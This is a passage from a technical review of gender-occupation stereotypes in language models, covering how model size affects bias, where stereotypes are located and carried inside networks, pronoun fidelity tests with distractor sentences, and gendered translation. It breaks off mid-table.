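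These results leave the consistent surplus of women without a good explanation. Developers may have deliberately corrected their models, but the published data for the two OLMo models don't show it. Developers may also train new models on answers written by older chatbots, which would spread the surplus from one company's models to another's. Nobody has tested this for occupations. The obvious test would be to retrain models on altered data, as researchers have done with pronouns in the original training text.

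### Larger models

A larger model has more capacity both to learn a stereotype and to learn when it is irrelevant. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found evidence of both in the RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 families of masked language models.

Their first test used the sentence "[MASK] worked as a/an [occupation]", where the model fills in the hidden word. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", correcting for how likely each pronoun was when the occupation was also hidden, to remove the model's default preference for "he". In RoBERTa and T5, the two families they could test this way, the average preference for the stereotypical pronoun grew with model size. Vig and colleagues had found a similar trend in GPT-2.

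The second test was Winogender, where the sentence determines who the pronoun refers to. On this test, larger models made fewer mistakes overall, and changing "he" to "she" changed their answers less often.

Tal and colleagues then looked at the remaining mistakes. They called a mistake gendered if the model got one version of a sentence right but the version with the other pronoun wrong. They called a gendered mistake stereotypical if the version the model got wrong was the one that contradicted the stereotype.

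| Model | Stereotypical mistakes, as a share of all mistakes | Anti-stereotypical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa large | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 16% | 1% |

These percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, and larger models make fewer mistakes. If a small model made 100 mistakes and 17% were stereotypical, it would make 17 stereotypical mistakes. If a larger one made 40 and 41% were stereotypical, it would make about 16. The share would more than double while the number of people misidentified because of the stereotype stayed almost the same. A user would be better off with the larger model, but its mistakes would be more one-sided because the increase in size had removed random errors faster than stereotypical ones.

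The conclusion that larger models are "more biased" therefore fits the first test better than the second. On Winogender, model size mainly changed the kind of mistake that remained.

Newer studies still disagree. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in 30 European languages on stereotypes about character, such as women being empathetic and men being leaders. Because the general preference for masculine forms varied between languages, they compared how strongly each model preferred those forms in sentences about male stereotypes and in sentences about female ones. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, both before and after instruction tuning. The study did not focus on occupations, so it supports the trend only indirectly.

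The format of the test also matters. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), larger models had clearly stronger gender preferences on three of five tests when the questions compared men and women directly, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. When the questions mentioned only one group at a time, the correlation between model size and gender preference was significant on just one test and negative on two. Models of similar size could also behave very differently. When told to answer at random on StereoSet, one model with 32 billion parameters still had a preference score of 58.5, while another with 35 billion scored −5.2, where 0 means no preference between groups.

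*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) covers nine models and reports the opposite trend. The smaller model in a family was generally more confident when guessing a person's gender. Versions adapted to medical text relied on stereotypes slightly more than the originals.

The storytelling results have no steady trend either. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, agreement with human stereotype ratings was 0.74 for the version with 2 billion parameters, 0.69 for 9 billion and 0.72 for 27 billion. Agreement was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o mini.

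## Where the stereotype is stored and moved inside the network

Researchers look for the parts of the network that produce the stereotype, which can't be identified by comparing the model's output with its training text, by changing one part while the model runs and measuring how its predictions change. In most of these experiments, much of the association is already present at the occupation word in the early layers. The results are less consistent about which attention heads matter and what information those heads carry.

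### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, which is the mediator here, also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin. Its direct effect is the effect of taking the drug with only as much aspirin as patients would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect of not taking the drug but still taking the extra aspirin it would have led them to take.

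In GPT-2, changing "nurse" to "man" corresponds to giving the drug, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. The outcome is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For the nurse, the calculation has these steps:

1. Run "The nurse said that". The ratio of "he" to "she" is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14.
2. Run "The man said that". The ratio is 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1.
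3. Calculate the total effect, which is the proportional change: 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
4. For the direct effect, run the prompt with "man" but hold the mediator at the value it had with "nurse".
5. For the indirect effect, run the prompt with "nurse" but give the mediator the value it had with "man".

Researchers can calculate these effects directly because they can run a language model on every version of the same prompt. Medical researchers have to estimate a drug's effects from groups of people, since one patient cannot both take the drug and not take it.

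Indirect effects can look misleadingly small on this scale. Suppose that giving some neurons their "man" values raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.56. This quadruples the odds, which is about 30% of the total change on the log-odds scale, but the indirect effect is only 3, compared with a total effect of 92.6.

The total effect also reflects how strongly a model associates "man" with "he", as well as the stereotype. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", changing "nurse" to "man" would still give a total effect of 12.1, because "he" is much more probable than "she" after "man". One model can therefore have a larger total effect than another just because it responds more strongly to "man". The template also matters a great deal, since the ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates.

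### Total effects in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues calculated average total effects for five trained versions of GPT-2 and an untrained one:

| Model | Occupation templates | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Distilled (6 layers) | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Small (12 layers) | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium (24 layers) | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Large (36 layers) | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
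| XL (48 layers) | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

For WinoBias and Winogender, the change swaps "she" and "he" at the end of the prompt, and the outcome compares two continuations, such as "was screaming" and "was caring". These effects are not comparable with those in the first column.

On WinoBias, the effect mostly grew with model size. The published figures are inflated because they exclude every example with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The trend also holds on the full set of 160 examples, where the effect was 0.12 for the small model and 0.66 for XL. On the occupation templates, the effect did not change steadily with model size, although it was by far the largest in XL.

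Vig and colleagues also report larger effects for stereotypically female occupations than for stereotypically male ones, and suggest that the stereotypes of women's jobs are stronger. However, the two labels may be swapped. For XL, the average effect is 255 for the group labelled female, 89 for the group labelled male and 225 overall, which implies that about 82% of the prompts were in the group labelled female. But in the published list of occupations, about 82% of those with a stereotype are stereotypically male.

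If the labels are reversed, a masculine default could explain the difference. The list labels "poet" and "baker" as female, but GPT-2 may give "he" a higher probability than "she" after both, so replacing them with "man" would have a smaller effect.

### Neurons at the occupation word

For the occupation templates, the mediators were neurons at the occupation word, where a neuron is one number in the word's vector, either in the embedding or after one of the layers. In GPT-2, the neurons with the strongest indirect effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, and the effects rose slightly again in the middle layers. In the small model, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer.

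A strong effect in the embeddings is partly guaranteed, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" turns one prompt into the other and produces the total effect by definition. The result shows that the difference between the words enters the network at the embeddings, but the embedding of "nurse" may not already favour "she". Later layers could add that association when they process the word.

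When Vig and colleagues changed all the neurons in the small model together, the effect was 112.3, but the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0. They concluded that neurons strengthen each other's effects. Some of this gap arises because the effects are measured as ratios. If ten neurons each multiply the odds by 1.5, their separate effects of 0.5 add up to 5, but their joint effect is 1.5¹⁰ − 1, or about 57. On the log-odds scale, their separate effects would add up to the joint effect.

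The concentration in the embeddings may also be specific to GPT-2. In four of the five other models that Vig and colleagues tested, the effects declined more gradually from layer to layer. In Transformer-XL, they rose through the first third of the layers.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

For the heads, Vig and colleagues used the WinoBias and Winogender prompts and swapped only the attention weights between the "she" and "he" versions.

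In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. A search that added the most influential head at each step picked its first six from layers 4 and 5 (counting from zero). Vig and colleagues found no such pattern in the untrained model.

They also looked at where the three most influential heads attended in an example:

- Head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, such as the nurse when the pronoun is "she".
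- Head 8 in layer 5 attended to the words after that person.
- Head 6 in layer 4 attended to the other person, who does not fit the stereotype.

Earlier work linked head 10 in layer 5 to coreference. The head may therefore have a general role in connecting pronouns with people, using gender as one of several clues, rather than being specialised for stereotypes.

In every model except the distilled one, the indirect effect through all the heads was larger than the direct effect, so attention weights account for most of the change in those models' predictions when "she" becomes "he". The rest of the change does not pass through the attention weights. For example, the embedding of "he" could make "was caring" less likely regardless of who was mentioned earlier in the sentence.

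The two experiments used different tasks, and the prompts for the heads already contained a pronoun, so together they don't establish that the early layers supply the stereotype and heads in layers 4 and 5 carry it to the pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) studies heads that read an explicit pronoun, and those heads may contribute little to predicting the first "she" after "The nurse said that".

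### Causal tracing in GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used a related method called causal tracing on GPT2-XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Causal tracing damages the information in the prompt, then looks for places where repairing the damage restores the model's preference:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The nurse is crying because", and the researchers record its internal values.
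2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the recorded values at one position and layer.

Cai and colleagues measured the absolute gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Across 1,000 sentences with a gender preference, the noise reduced the average gap by 0.229 in GPT2-XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. Restoring one feed-forward or attention layer had little effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

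Restoration worked best in the lower feed-forward layers at the last token of the occupation and in the upper attention layers at the last word of the prompt. In a further test, Cai and colleagues restored the residual stream at a lower layer but left the feed-forward outputs corrupted. The lower layers then lost their effect, while the upper layers kept most of theirs. They concluded that the lower feed-forward layers generate the gender association from the occupation word, and that upper attention layers later retrieve it for the prediction.

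The evidence for the lower feed-forward layers is more informative than the evidence for the upper layers at the last position. A strong effect in those upper layers is almost unavoidable, because all the information about the occupation has to reach the last position before the model can choose a pronoun. Cai and colleagues do not consider that effect a new insight. The use of ten-layer windows also makes the locations less precise, and upper feed-forward layers contributed in GPT2-XL in a way that was less visible in GPT-J.

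Another problem is that the measure ignores the direction of the gap, so it would show no change if noise turned a 20-point preference for "she" into a 20-point preference for "he". This could happen after "nurse" if the model defaults to "he" when it cannot identify the occupation.

As a check, Cai and colleagues edited the feed-forward layers to make the two pronouns equally likely. In GPT-J, editing layers 3 to 8 reduced the average gap on the occupation templates from 23.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Editing middle layers reduced it to 12.8, and editing upper layers left it at 23.1. These results support an early origin, but the researchers designed every edit around the vector at the occupation word. By the upper layers, attention heads have probably already copied the relevant information from that word. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from upper feed-forward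 layers at the last word of the prompt.

### Feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, found such a contribution in LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They also separated the stereotype from gender that is part of a word's meaning. Each occupation had two ratings from people, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, scores 0 for its meaning and 0.6 for its stereotype. They then fitted this equation:

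P(he) − P(she) = a_s × stereotype + a_f × meaning + b

The intercept b measures the masculine default. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a_s was 0.235, a_f was 0.320 and b was 0.072, so meaning had more influence than stereotype, and "he" had a general advantage.

Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise to the occupation, restored the output of individual feed-forward layers, and repeated the fit. The effects were clearest in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. The later layers seemed to carry less information about gender that is part of a word's meaning. The very last layers slightly weakened the stereotype.

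The later effect fits Chen, Bruna and Bietti's suggestion that a feed-forward layer at the last word could supply the stereotype. In that case, the attention heads might carry only the fact that the speaker is a nurse.

The effects of attention were spread over more layers and positions. Limisiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attention mainly passes on bias from the feed-forward layers. But the effects would also be spread out if many attention heads each added a little bias, so the spread alone does not show which explanation is right.

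In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, write descriptions of patients with particular diseases. They replaced the feed-forward output at the last token of the disease's name with the output for "Male" in "The patient is Male". The replacement had the strongest influence on the patient's gender at layer 18, a middle layer.

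They then took the output for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and inserted it into the occupation templates. They chose 46 sentences in which the model had written a female pronoun, used 20 to tune the strength of the change, and tested it on the other 26. The change removed the female pronoun in 25 of them. For example, "The nurse was fired because she repeatedly failed" became "The nurse was fired because he repeatedly failed."

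A male signal from a medical term can therefore override the pronoun for a nurse, which suggests that the model uses a shared representation of gender in the two contexts. However, the intervention multiplied the signal by five, and in the medical prompts, inserting "Male" at its original strength did not change the patient's gender. The experiment shows that layer 18 is a good place to control the pronoun, but the model may not normally get the nurse stereotype from there.

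### Components that change between models

If a stereotype had a fixed location, the same components should remain important after small changes to the model or the prompt. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) repeated the mediation analysis on several versions of GPT-2 small. One had been trained further on text with swapped genders to reduce its bias, and others had been trained to detect toxic comments.

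The strongest neurons stayed in the embeddings and the first layer, but the top attention heads were in different layers depending on the training. They were in layer 0 in the original model, layers 1 and 5 after training on the gender-swapped text, and layer 10 after training on toxic comments. In a model trained on both, they were in layer 0.

This evidence is weak because it comes from attention maps for two sentences about a driver and a housekeeper. The result for the original model also conflicts with Vig and colleagues' finding that the top heads of the small GPT-2 were in layers 4 and 5. The choice of examples may therefore account for some of the apparent movement. However, head 10 in layer 5, the strongest in Vig and colleagues' analysis, was among the top heads after training on gender-swapped text.

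In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied the connections between components instead of whole components. Each connection, called an edge, runs from the output of one head or feed-forward layer to the input of a later one. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they used a method that estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The prompts had the form "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". In the comparison run, a meaningless or neutral word replaced the occupation.

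The important edges were concentrated in certain layers, which differed between GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. Many of the gender edges stayed the same when the sentence changed to "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". The edges for nationality stereotypes overlapped much less between two similar phrasings, and they changed when the researchers trained the models further on Shakespeare. The paper describes bias components in general as unstable after further training, but the published comparison covers only the nationality prompts, so the effect on the gender edges is still unknown.

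Chandna and colleagues also replaced the signals along the top-ranked edges with those from the comparison run. Measured gender bias on the first kind of sentence fell by 22% in GPT-2 Small, 29% in Llama-2 and only 3% in GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large's performance on a test of recognising grammatical sentences fell by 6%, so edges that carry gender associations evidently also serve other functions.

Any large disruption might reduce bias and damage grammar, so the experiment needs a comparison with random edges. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, which studied how models complete sentences about "us" and "them". Changing the top-ranked edges reduced the bias more than changing the same number of random edges, but it also considerably worsened general language performance. The same may hold for occupations, which the study did not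 test.

Instruction tuning seems to move these effects less than the results for GPT-2 might suggest. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on small models from four families, including base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model's base and tuned versions had similar patterns across layers. Values from the base model also restored the tuned model's preferences about as well as the tuned model's own values did, and vice versa.

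The test sentences, taken from StereoSet, compared descriptive words such as "lazy" and "diligent" instead of pronouns. Instruction tuning had also barely changed the weights, which makes the similarity less surprising. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that tuning routinely moves a stereotype to a different part of the network.

### Testing what a head does

Quirke separates four kinds of evidence about an attention head, which research papers often treat as one:

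- **Necessity:** switching the head off damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** researchers can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- **Repair:** restoring the head's output in the same prompt reverses the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the output to another prompt changes the answer in the expected way.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares the activity of attention heads when a pronoun matches an occupation's gender stereotype and when it contradicts it. It finds the largest differences in layers 0 and 8, and suggests that specific heads are responsible for the bias. The comparison does not establish that these heads cause the bias, because a head may respond differently to the two cases without affecting the prediction.

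Quirke tested attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. Many heads passed the tests for necessity, decodability and repair, but none of those tested for transfer carried a specific calculation to another prompt.

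These failures do not rule out such heads. The same general approach did transfer a known signal when the receiving prompt left the task unclear. In a very small model trained for the purpose, it overrode the task in one of three training runs, while the other two had not formed a strong signal to transfer. Quirke did not test gender, and a pronoun preference may be easier to transfer than a calculation.

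The experiments with "man" and "prostate" move values between prompts, but they lack the control in Quirke's clock-time example, where the inserted output came from another prompt of the same kind. For occupations, researchers could insert a head's output from "The engineer said that" into "The nurse said that", then do the same with its output from "The secretary said that". If the head carries gender, the first insertion should make "he" more likely and the second should have little effect on the pronoun. If both have the same effect, the head is probably carrying something more general. Removing heads permanently, as in pruning, shows whether they are necessary but not whether they carry gender or something more general.

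### What location can show about amplification

These experiments compare a prompt containing "nurse" with one containing "man", or a clean prompt with a noisy one. None of them uses the training text as a baseline. Suppose 80% of the relevant pronouns after "nurse" in the training text are "she", and the model also gives "she" a probability of 80%. If one head carries all of this association to the last word, it will have a large indirect effect even though the model hasn't amplified the association.

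Vig and colleagues write that GPT-2 amplifies the effect for occupations with stronger stereotypes. Their evidence is that the logarithm of the total effect correlates with people's ratings (0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model), but a model that reproduced its training text exactly could show the same correlation. They also use "amplify" for components whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, which again involves no comparison with the training text.

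The regression that Limisiewicz and colleagues used could be adapted to test for amplification. Researchers would replace the human ratings with the log-odds of "she" over "he" in the training text, and use the model's log-odds as the outcome. If the slope across occupations were 1.3, they could replace the attention weights with those from "The person said that", leave the values unchanged and fit the line again. A fall to 1.0 would mean that the differences in attention weights between occupations account for an amount equal to the excess above 1. A fall to 0.2 would mean that these differences also account for most of the association the model correctly learned from the text.

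Even then, it may be impossible to assign the excess to one component. Suppose the log-odds after "nurse" are 1.4 in the text, while three components in the model contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1.8. Switching off the third would lower the total to 1.4, but so would halving the contribution of the first. Experiments can measure all three contributions, and comparing their sum with the text shows that it is too large, but neither determines which contribution should be smaller.

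## When the text states a gender that contradicts the stereotype

In "The nurse said that", the model has no information about the nurse's gender, so it can only rely on associations. Ordinary text often supplies that information, and it may contradict the stereotype. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day," followed by "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply." The model then has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

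The correct answer is "they", because the text has already used that pronoun for the technician. Answering "she" suggests that the model copied the most recent pronoun, and answering "he" suggests that it followed the stereotype of technicians.

### The RUFF test

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, created RUFF, a dataset of more than five million short texts of this kind. Each text introduces a person by occupation and pronoun, and ends with a sentence about that person in which the pronoun is missing. Up to five distractor sentences, about someone who uses a different pronoun, may come in between. The texts cover the 60 Winogender occupations and the pronouns "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe" (a newer gender-neutral pronoun). Two people who filled in 600 of the gaps were each right 99.8% of the time.

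The researchers tested 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For most models, they filled the gap with each pronoun in turn and took the most probable version as the answer, so random guessing would score 25%. Without distractors, the best model was right 95% of the time. A single distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored only 37%. Masked language models did much better, and one still scored 87%.

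Gautam and colleagues also sorted the mistakes. In some, the model copied another person's pronoun from a distractor, and in others it used the pronoun it preferred when given only the last sentence. Copying was the more common mistake in most models. In left-to-right models, its share of the mistakes grew with each added distractor, to just under 85%.

Larger models were generally more prone to copying the distractor and less prone to falling back. This seems to contradict Tal and colleagues, who found that larger models' mistakes on Winogender were more often stereotypical. But a Winogender sentence contains only one pronoun, so models have no other person's pronoun to copy.

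In RUFF, the first pronoun in the text is always the correct one, a weakness the paper acknowledges. A model could get a perfect score by copying that pronoun without working out who is being referred to.

The distractor effect persists in some newer models and in German, which marks gender more than English does. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) is a German version of the test, in which the article and the noun usually show the person's gender. "Die Tierärztin", for example, can only be a female vet. Without any introduction, the models nearly always chose the matching pronoun for masculine and feminine nouns. Distractors still lowered accuracy sharply, including in Llama 3.3 70B, and most mistakes repeated the distractor's pronoun. The models made these mistakes even though the feminine noun was in the same sentence as the gap.

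### Binding, recency and stereotype

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* looks inside ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, using "he", "she" and "they". On average, their accuracy fell from 79% without a distractor to 58% with one. The researchers proposed three mechanisms that could compete to determine the answer:

- **Binding** connects the technician to the pronoun the text gave them ("they").
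- **Recency** repeats the last pronoun in the text ("she").
- **Stereotype** uses the pronoun the model associates with the job ("he").

To test whether a model contains each mechanism, the researchers swapped part of its residual stream between two prompts. Information such as the technician's pronoun may be spread over thousands of numbers in the residual stream, so the method learns a rotation that gathers it into a smaller set of coordinates, called a subspace. They then replaced these coordinates in one prompt with their values from another, undid the rotation and let the model finish its computation.

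For example, one prompt introduces the technician as "they" and the customer as "he", and a second prompt introduces the technician as "she". If the subspace encodes the binding, copying its contents from the second prompt to the first should change the answer to "she". Recency and the stereotype both favor "he", so neither could explain that change.

The researchers trained these swaps on six of the models. At the best layer for each mechanism, the swap produced the predicted answer in 60% to 100% of cases. No mechanism had the highest rate in every model. The published tables are inconsistent about some of the best layers (for OLMo 7B, one lists layers 14 and 16 and another lists layers 0, 6 and 8), so they don't reliably show where each mechanism is.

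The researchers then tested each subspace on prompts designed to isolate the other mechanisms. The recency subspace was usually distinct. In Gemma 9B, it gave the predicted answer on 99% of the prompts that isolate recency, compared with 26% for the binding subspace and 14% for the stereotype subspace. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same prompts, which suggests they overlap. On the prompts that isolate binding, the binding subspace was not the best of the three in any model. The evidence for a separate binding mechanism is therefore weaker than the evidence for a separate recency mechanism.

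### How well the three mechanisms predict the answer

To combine the mechanisms, the researchers fitted a simple formula to all ten models:

logit(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

Here a is a possible answer, and g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype would each produce. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the technician example, the score of "they" is w_G, the score of "she" is w_R(she), and the score of "he" is w_S(he). A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If two mechanisms would produce the same pronoun, their weights add.

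The researchers compared these probabilities with those the models gave after the whole residual stream was swapped. The similarity, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ranged from 0.915 for Qwen 7B to 0.995 for OLMo 1B, where 1 means identical probabilities. The paper presents this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the measure isn't a percentage of correct predictions. If a model gave the three pronouns probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, a formula that gave each of them a third would score about 0.90. The values near 0.99 are impressive, but a formula can score 0.92 and still make large errors.

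Removing both recency and stereotype from the formula lowered the similarity for nine of the ten models, for example from 0.915 to 0.700 for Qwen 7B. Removing binding usually made little difference, and for OLMo 13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that binding can add noise. But setting binding's weight to zero in the full formula is equivalent to removing it, so a higher similarity without binding points to a problem with the fit and doesn't show that binding makes the model's own answers worse.

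The researchers defined a "stereotype" as the pronoun each model prefers for an occupation without any introduction, which can differ from the social stereotype. OLMo 1B preferred "he" for every occupation, including nurse and secretary, so its "stereotype" mechanism is a masculine default. OLMo 7B preferred "she" for nearly every occupation, including engineer, and Llama 70B preferred "they" for most occupations.

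### Two ways of copying a pronoun

The same study also looked for the attention heads responsible. It separates heads that copy the pronoun belonging to the occupation from heads that copy the most recent pronoun. To find the first group, the researchers compared prompts in which the technician came before the customer with prompts in which the order was reversed. They moved each head's output at the last position from one prompt to the other and measured how much more likely the technician's pronoun became. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads together:

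| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

OLMo 1B depends heavily on 11 heads, but removing the corresponding heads from Llama 8B lowered its accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Llama may use many heads for this task, or other heads may compensate when these are removed.

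The researchers used 50 examples to choose the heads and another 50 to measure the effect. The fall in OLMo 1B, from 47 correct answers to 8, is far too large to be chance, but the change in Llama 8B is only two answers. The examples also seem unusually easy, since OLMo 1B started at 94% on them but scored only 43% on the study's RUFF prompts with one distractor.

According to the researchers, binding and stereotype share this copying route because both retrieve a pronoun that belongs to the occupation. The overlap between the two subspaces supports this view. The head experiment adds little support, because the pronoun stated for the technician in the published example is "he", which is also the stereotypical one. A test with a technician called "she" or "they" would show whether the same heads carry the stated pronoun when it contradicts the stereotype.

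Copying the most recent pronoun seems to involve more heads, each with a smaller effect. Switching off 61 of them in OLMo 13B lowered accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.64. Switching off one head in Qwen 7B raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, and switching off 21 in Llama 8B raised it from 0.48 to 0.76. These heads had been copying the customer's pronoun into a sentence about the technician, so attention can cause a wrong pronoun without carrying any stereotype.

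### Stated gender in translation

Translation is a useful test because many languages require a gender where English has none. In one English sentence, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". Italian has a masculine and a feminine form for "the housekeeper", and "he" requires the masculine. When Manna and colleagues gave this sentence to ChatGPT in July 2026, it wrote the feminine "la governante", as it did when the sentence contained "she".

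A model that always made housekeepers female would be right whenever the pronoun was "she", so a correct translation of a single sentence doesn't show that the model used the pronoun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, therefore counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model translated both the "he" and the "she" version correctly. Llama 2 got 48.9% of individual sentences right, but 13.1% of pairs.

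They also compared Llama 2 with two versions adapted for translation. When the text used "she" for someone in a stereotypically male job, Llama 2 chose a feminine form 9.9% of the time. After further training on translated and other text, the figure was 8.4%. Instruction tuning, which produced the final model, TowerInstruct, raised it to 40.9%. Accuracy for men in stereotypically female jobs fell from 70.2% to 58.4%, so part of the change was a general shift towards feminine forms.

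To measure each model's default, they replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and counted how often it still chose a masculine form. The later study by Manna and colleagues, which added newer models, gives these results for Italian:

| Model | Pairs with both versions correct | Masculine forms with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 85.8% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 85.7% |
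| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 43.2% | 78.1% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 64.3% | 89.1% |

TowerPlus was the best at using the stated pronoun but also had the strongest masculine default. The same was true in Spanish, French and German, where it got 70.5% to 87.0% of the pairs right and chose masculine forms for "they" around 90% of the time. Training can evidently teach a model to override its masculine default when the text states a gender, without weakening that default.

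The masculine forms are not necessarily errors, since these languages traditionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown.

### Heads that counteract the default

In the experiment described earlier, switching off the four TowerInstruct heads that ranked highest for attention to "he" or "she" changed most of the correct feminine Italian forms to masculine, but changed few of the correct masculine forms to feminine. The same asymmetry appeared in French and Spanish, and in the other two models adapted for translation, although TowerPlus was less affected.

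The published results also separate pronouns that match the stereotype from those that contradict it. This table shows how often the Italian form changed gender:

| Model | "She", female job | "She", male job | "He", male job | "He", female job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, 4 heads off | 69.3% | 78.5% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| GemmaX2, 12 heads off | 31.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| TowerPlus, 7 heads off | 28.8% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

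In GemmaX2, the heads mattered most when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype. Without them, 69.8% of the women in stereotypically male jobs were translated as men, compared with 31.3% of the women in stereotypically female jobs. Some of the men in stereotypically female jobs were translated as women, which a masculine default cannot explain. These heads therefore counteract both the masculine default and stereotypes about particular jobs. In TowerPlus, the stereotype made little difference.

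Manna and colleagues describe this as a correction mechanism that responds mainly to feminine pronouns. However, heads that responded equally to "he" and "she" could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that the log-odds of a feminine form are −2 by default, and that the heads add 4 for "she" and subtract 4 for "he":

| | With the heads | Without the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Text says "she" | +2 (88% feminine) | −2 (12% feminine) |
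| Text says "he" | −6 (99.8% masculine) | −2 (88% masculine) |

Switching off the heads flips the preferred form after "she" but not after "he", although the heads shift the preference by the same amount in both directions. In the real models, the probability of the masculine form barely changed, which fits a response mainly to "she" somewhat better than an equal response to both pronouns. A very strong default could also explain the small change. Heads that the ranking missed may carry the information from "he".

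Either way, these heads make the translation less stereotyped when the text says that an engineer is a woman. They copy information, just like a head that copies the association from "nurse", but they copy it from a different word. Attention can therefore weaken a stereotype as well as transmit it.

The experiment covers only sentences that the models had already translated correctly. For TowerInstruct, that was 358 of the 1,582 pairs. On the remaining pairs, the same heads may have too little effect to overcome the default, or they may not attend to the pronoun at all.

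### When the stated gender doesn't reach the occupation

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) studied a model that seems to lack the correction. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the model's vectors for words such as "father" and "mother", and applied it to the vector for the job title in sentences like "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). If the model uses the context, the vector for "plumber" should move to the female side.

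The classifier matched the stated gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones. Dutch has feminine forms for some jobs, such as "directrice" for a female director. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the classifier matched the stated gender 83% of the time when the sentence used a feminine form and 9% of the time when it used the general form.

The accuracies for the general forms imply that the subject of the sentence had almost no effect:

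| Job title | Classified as female when the subject is a man | When the subject is a woman |
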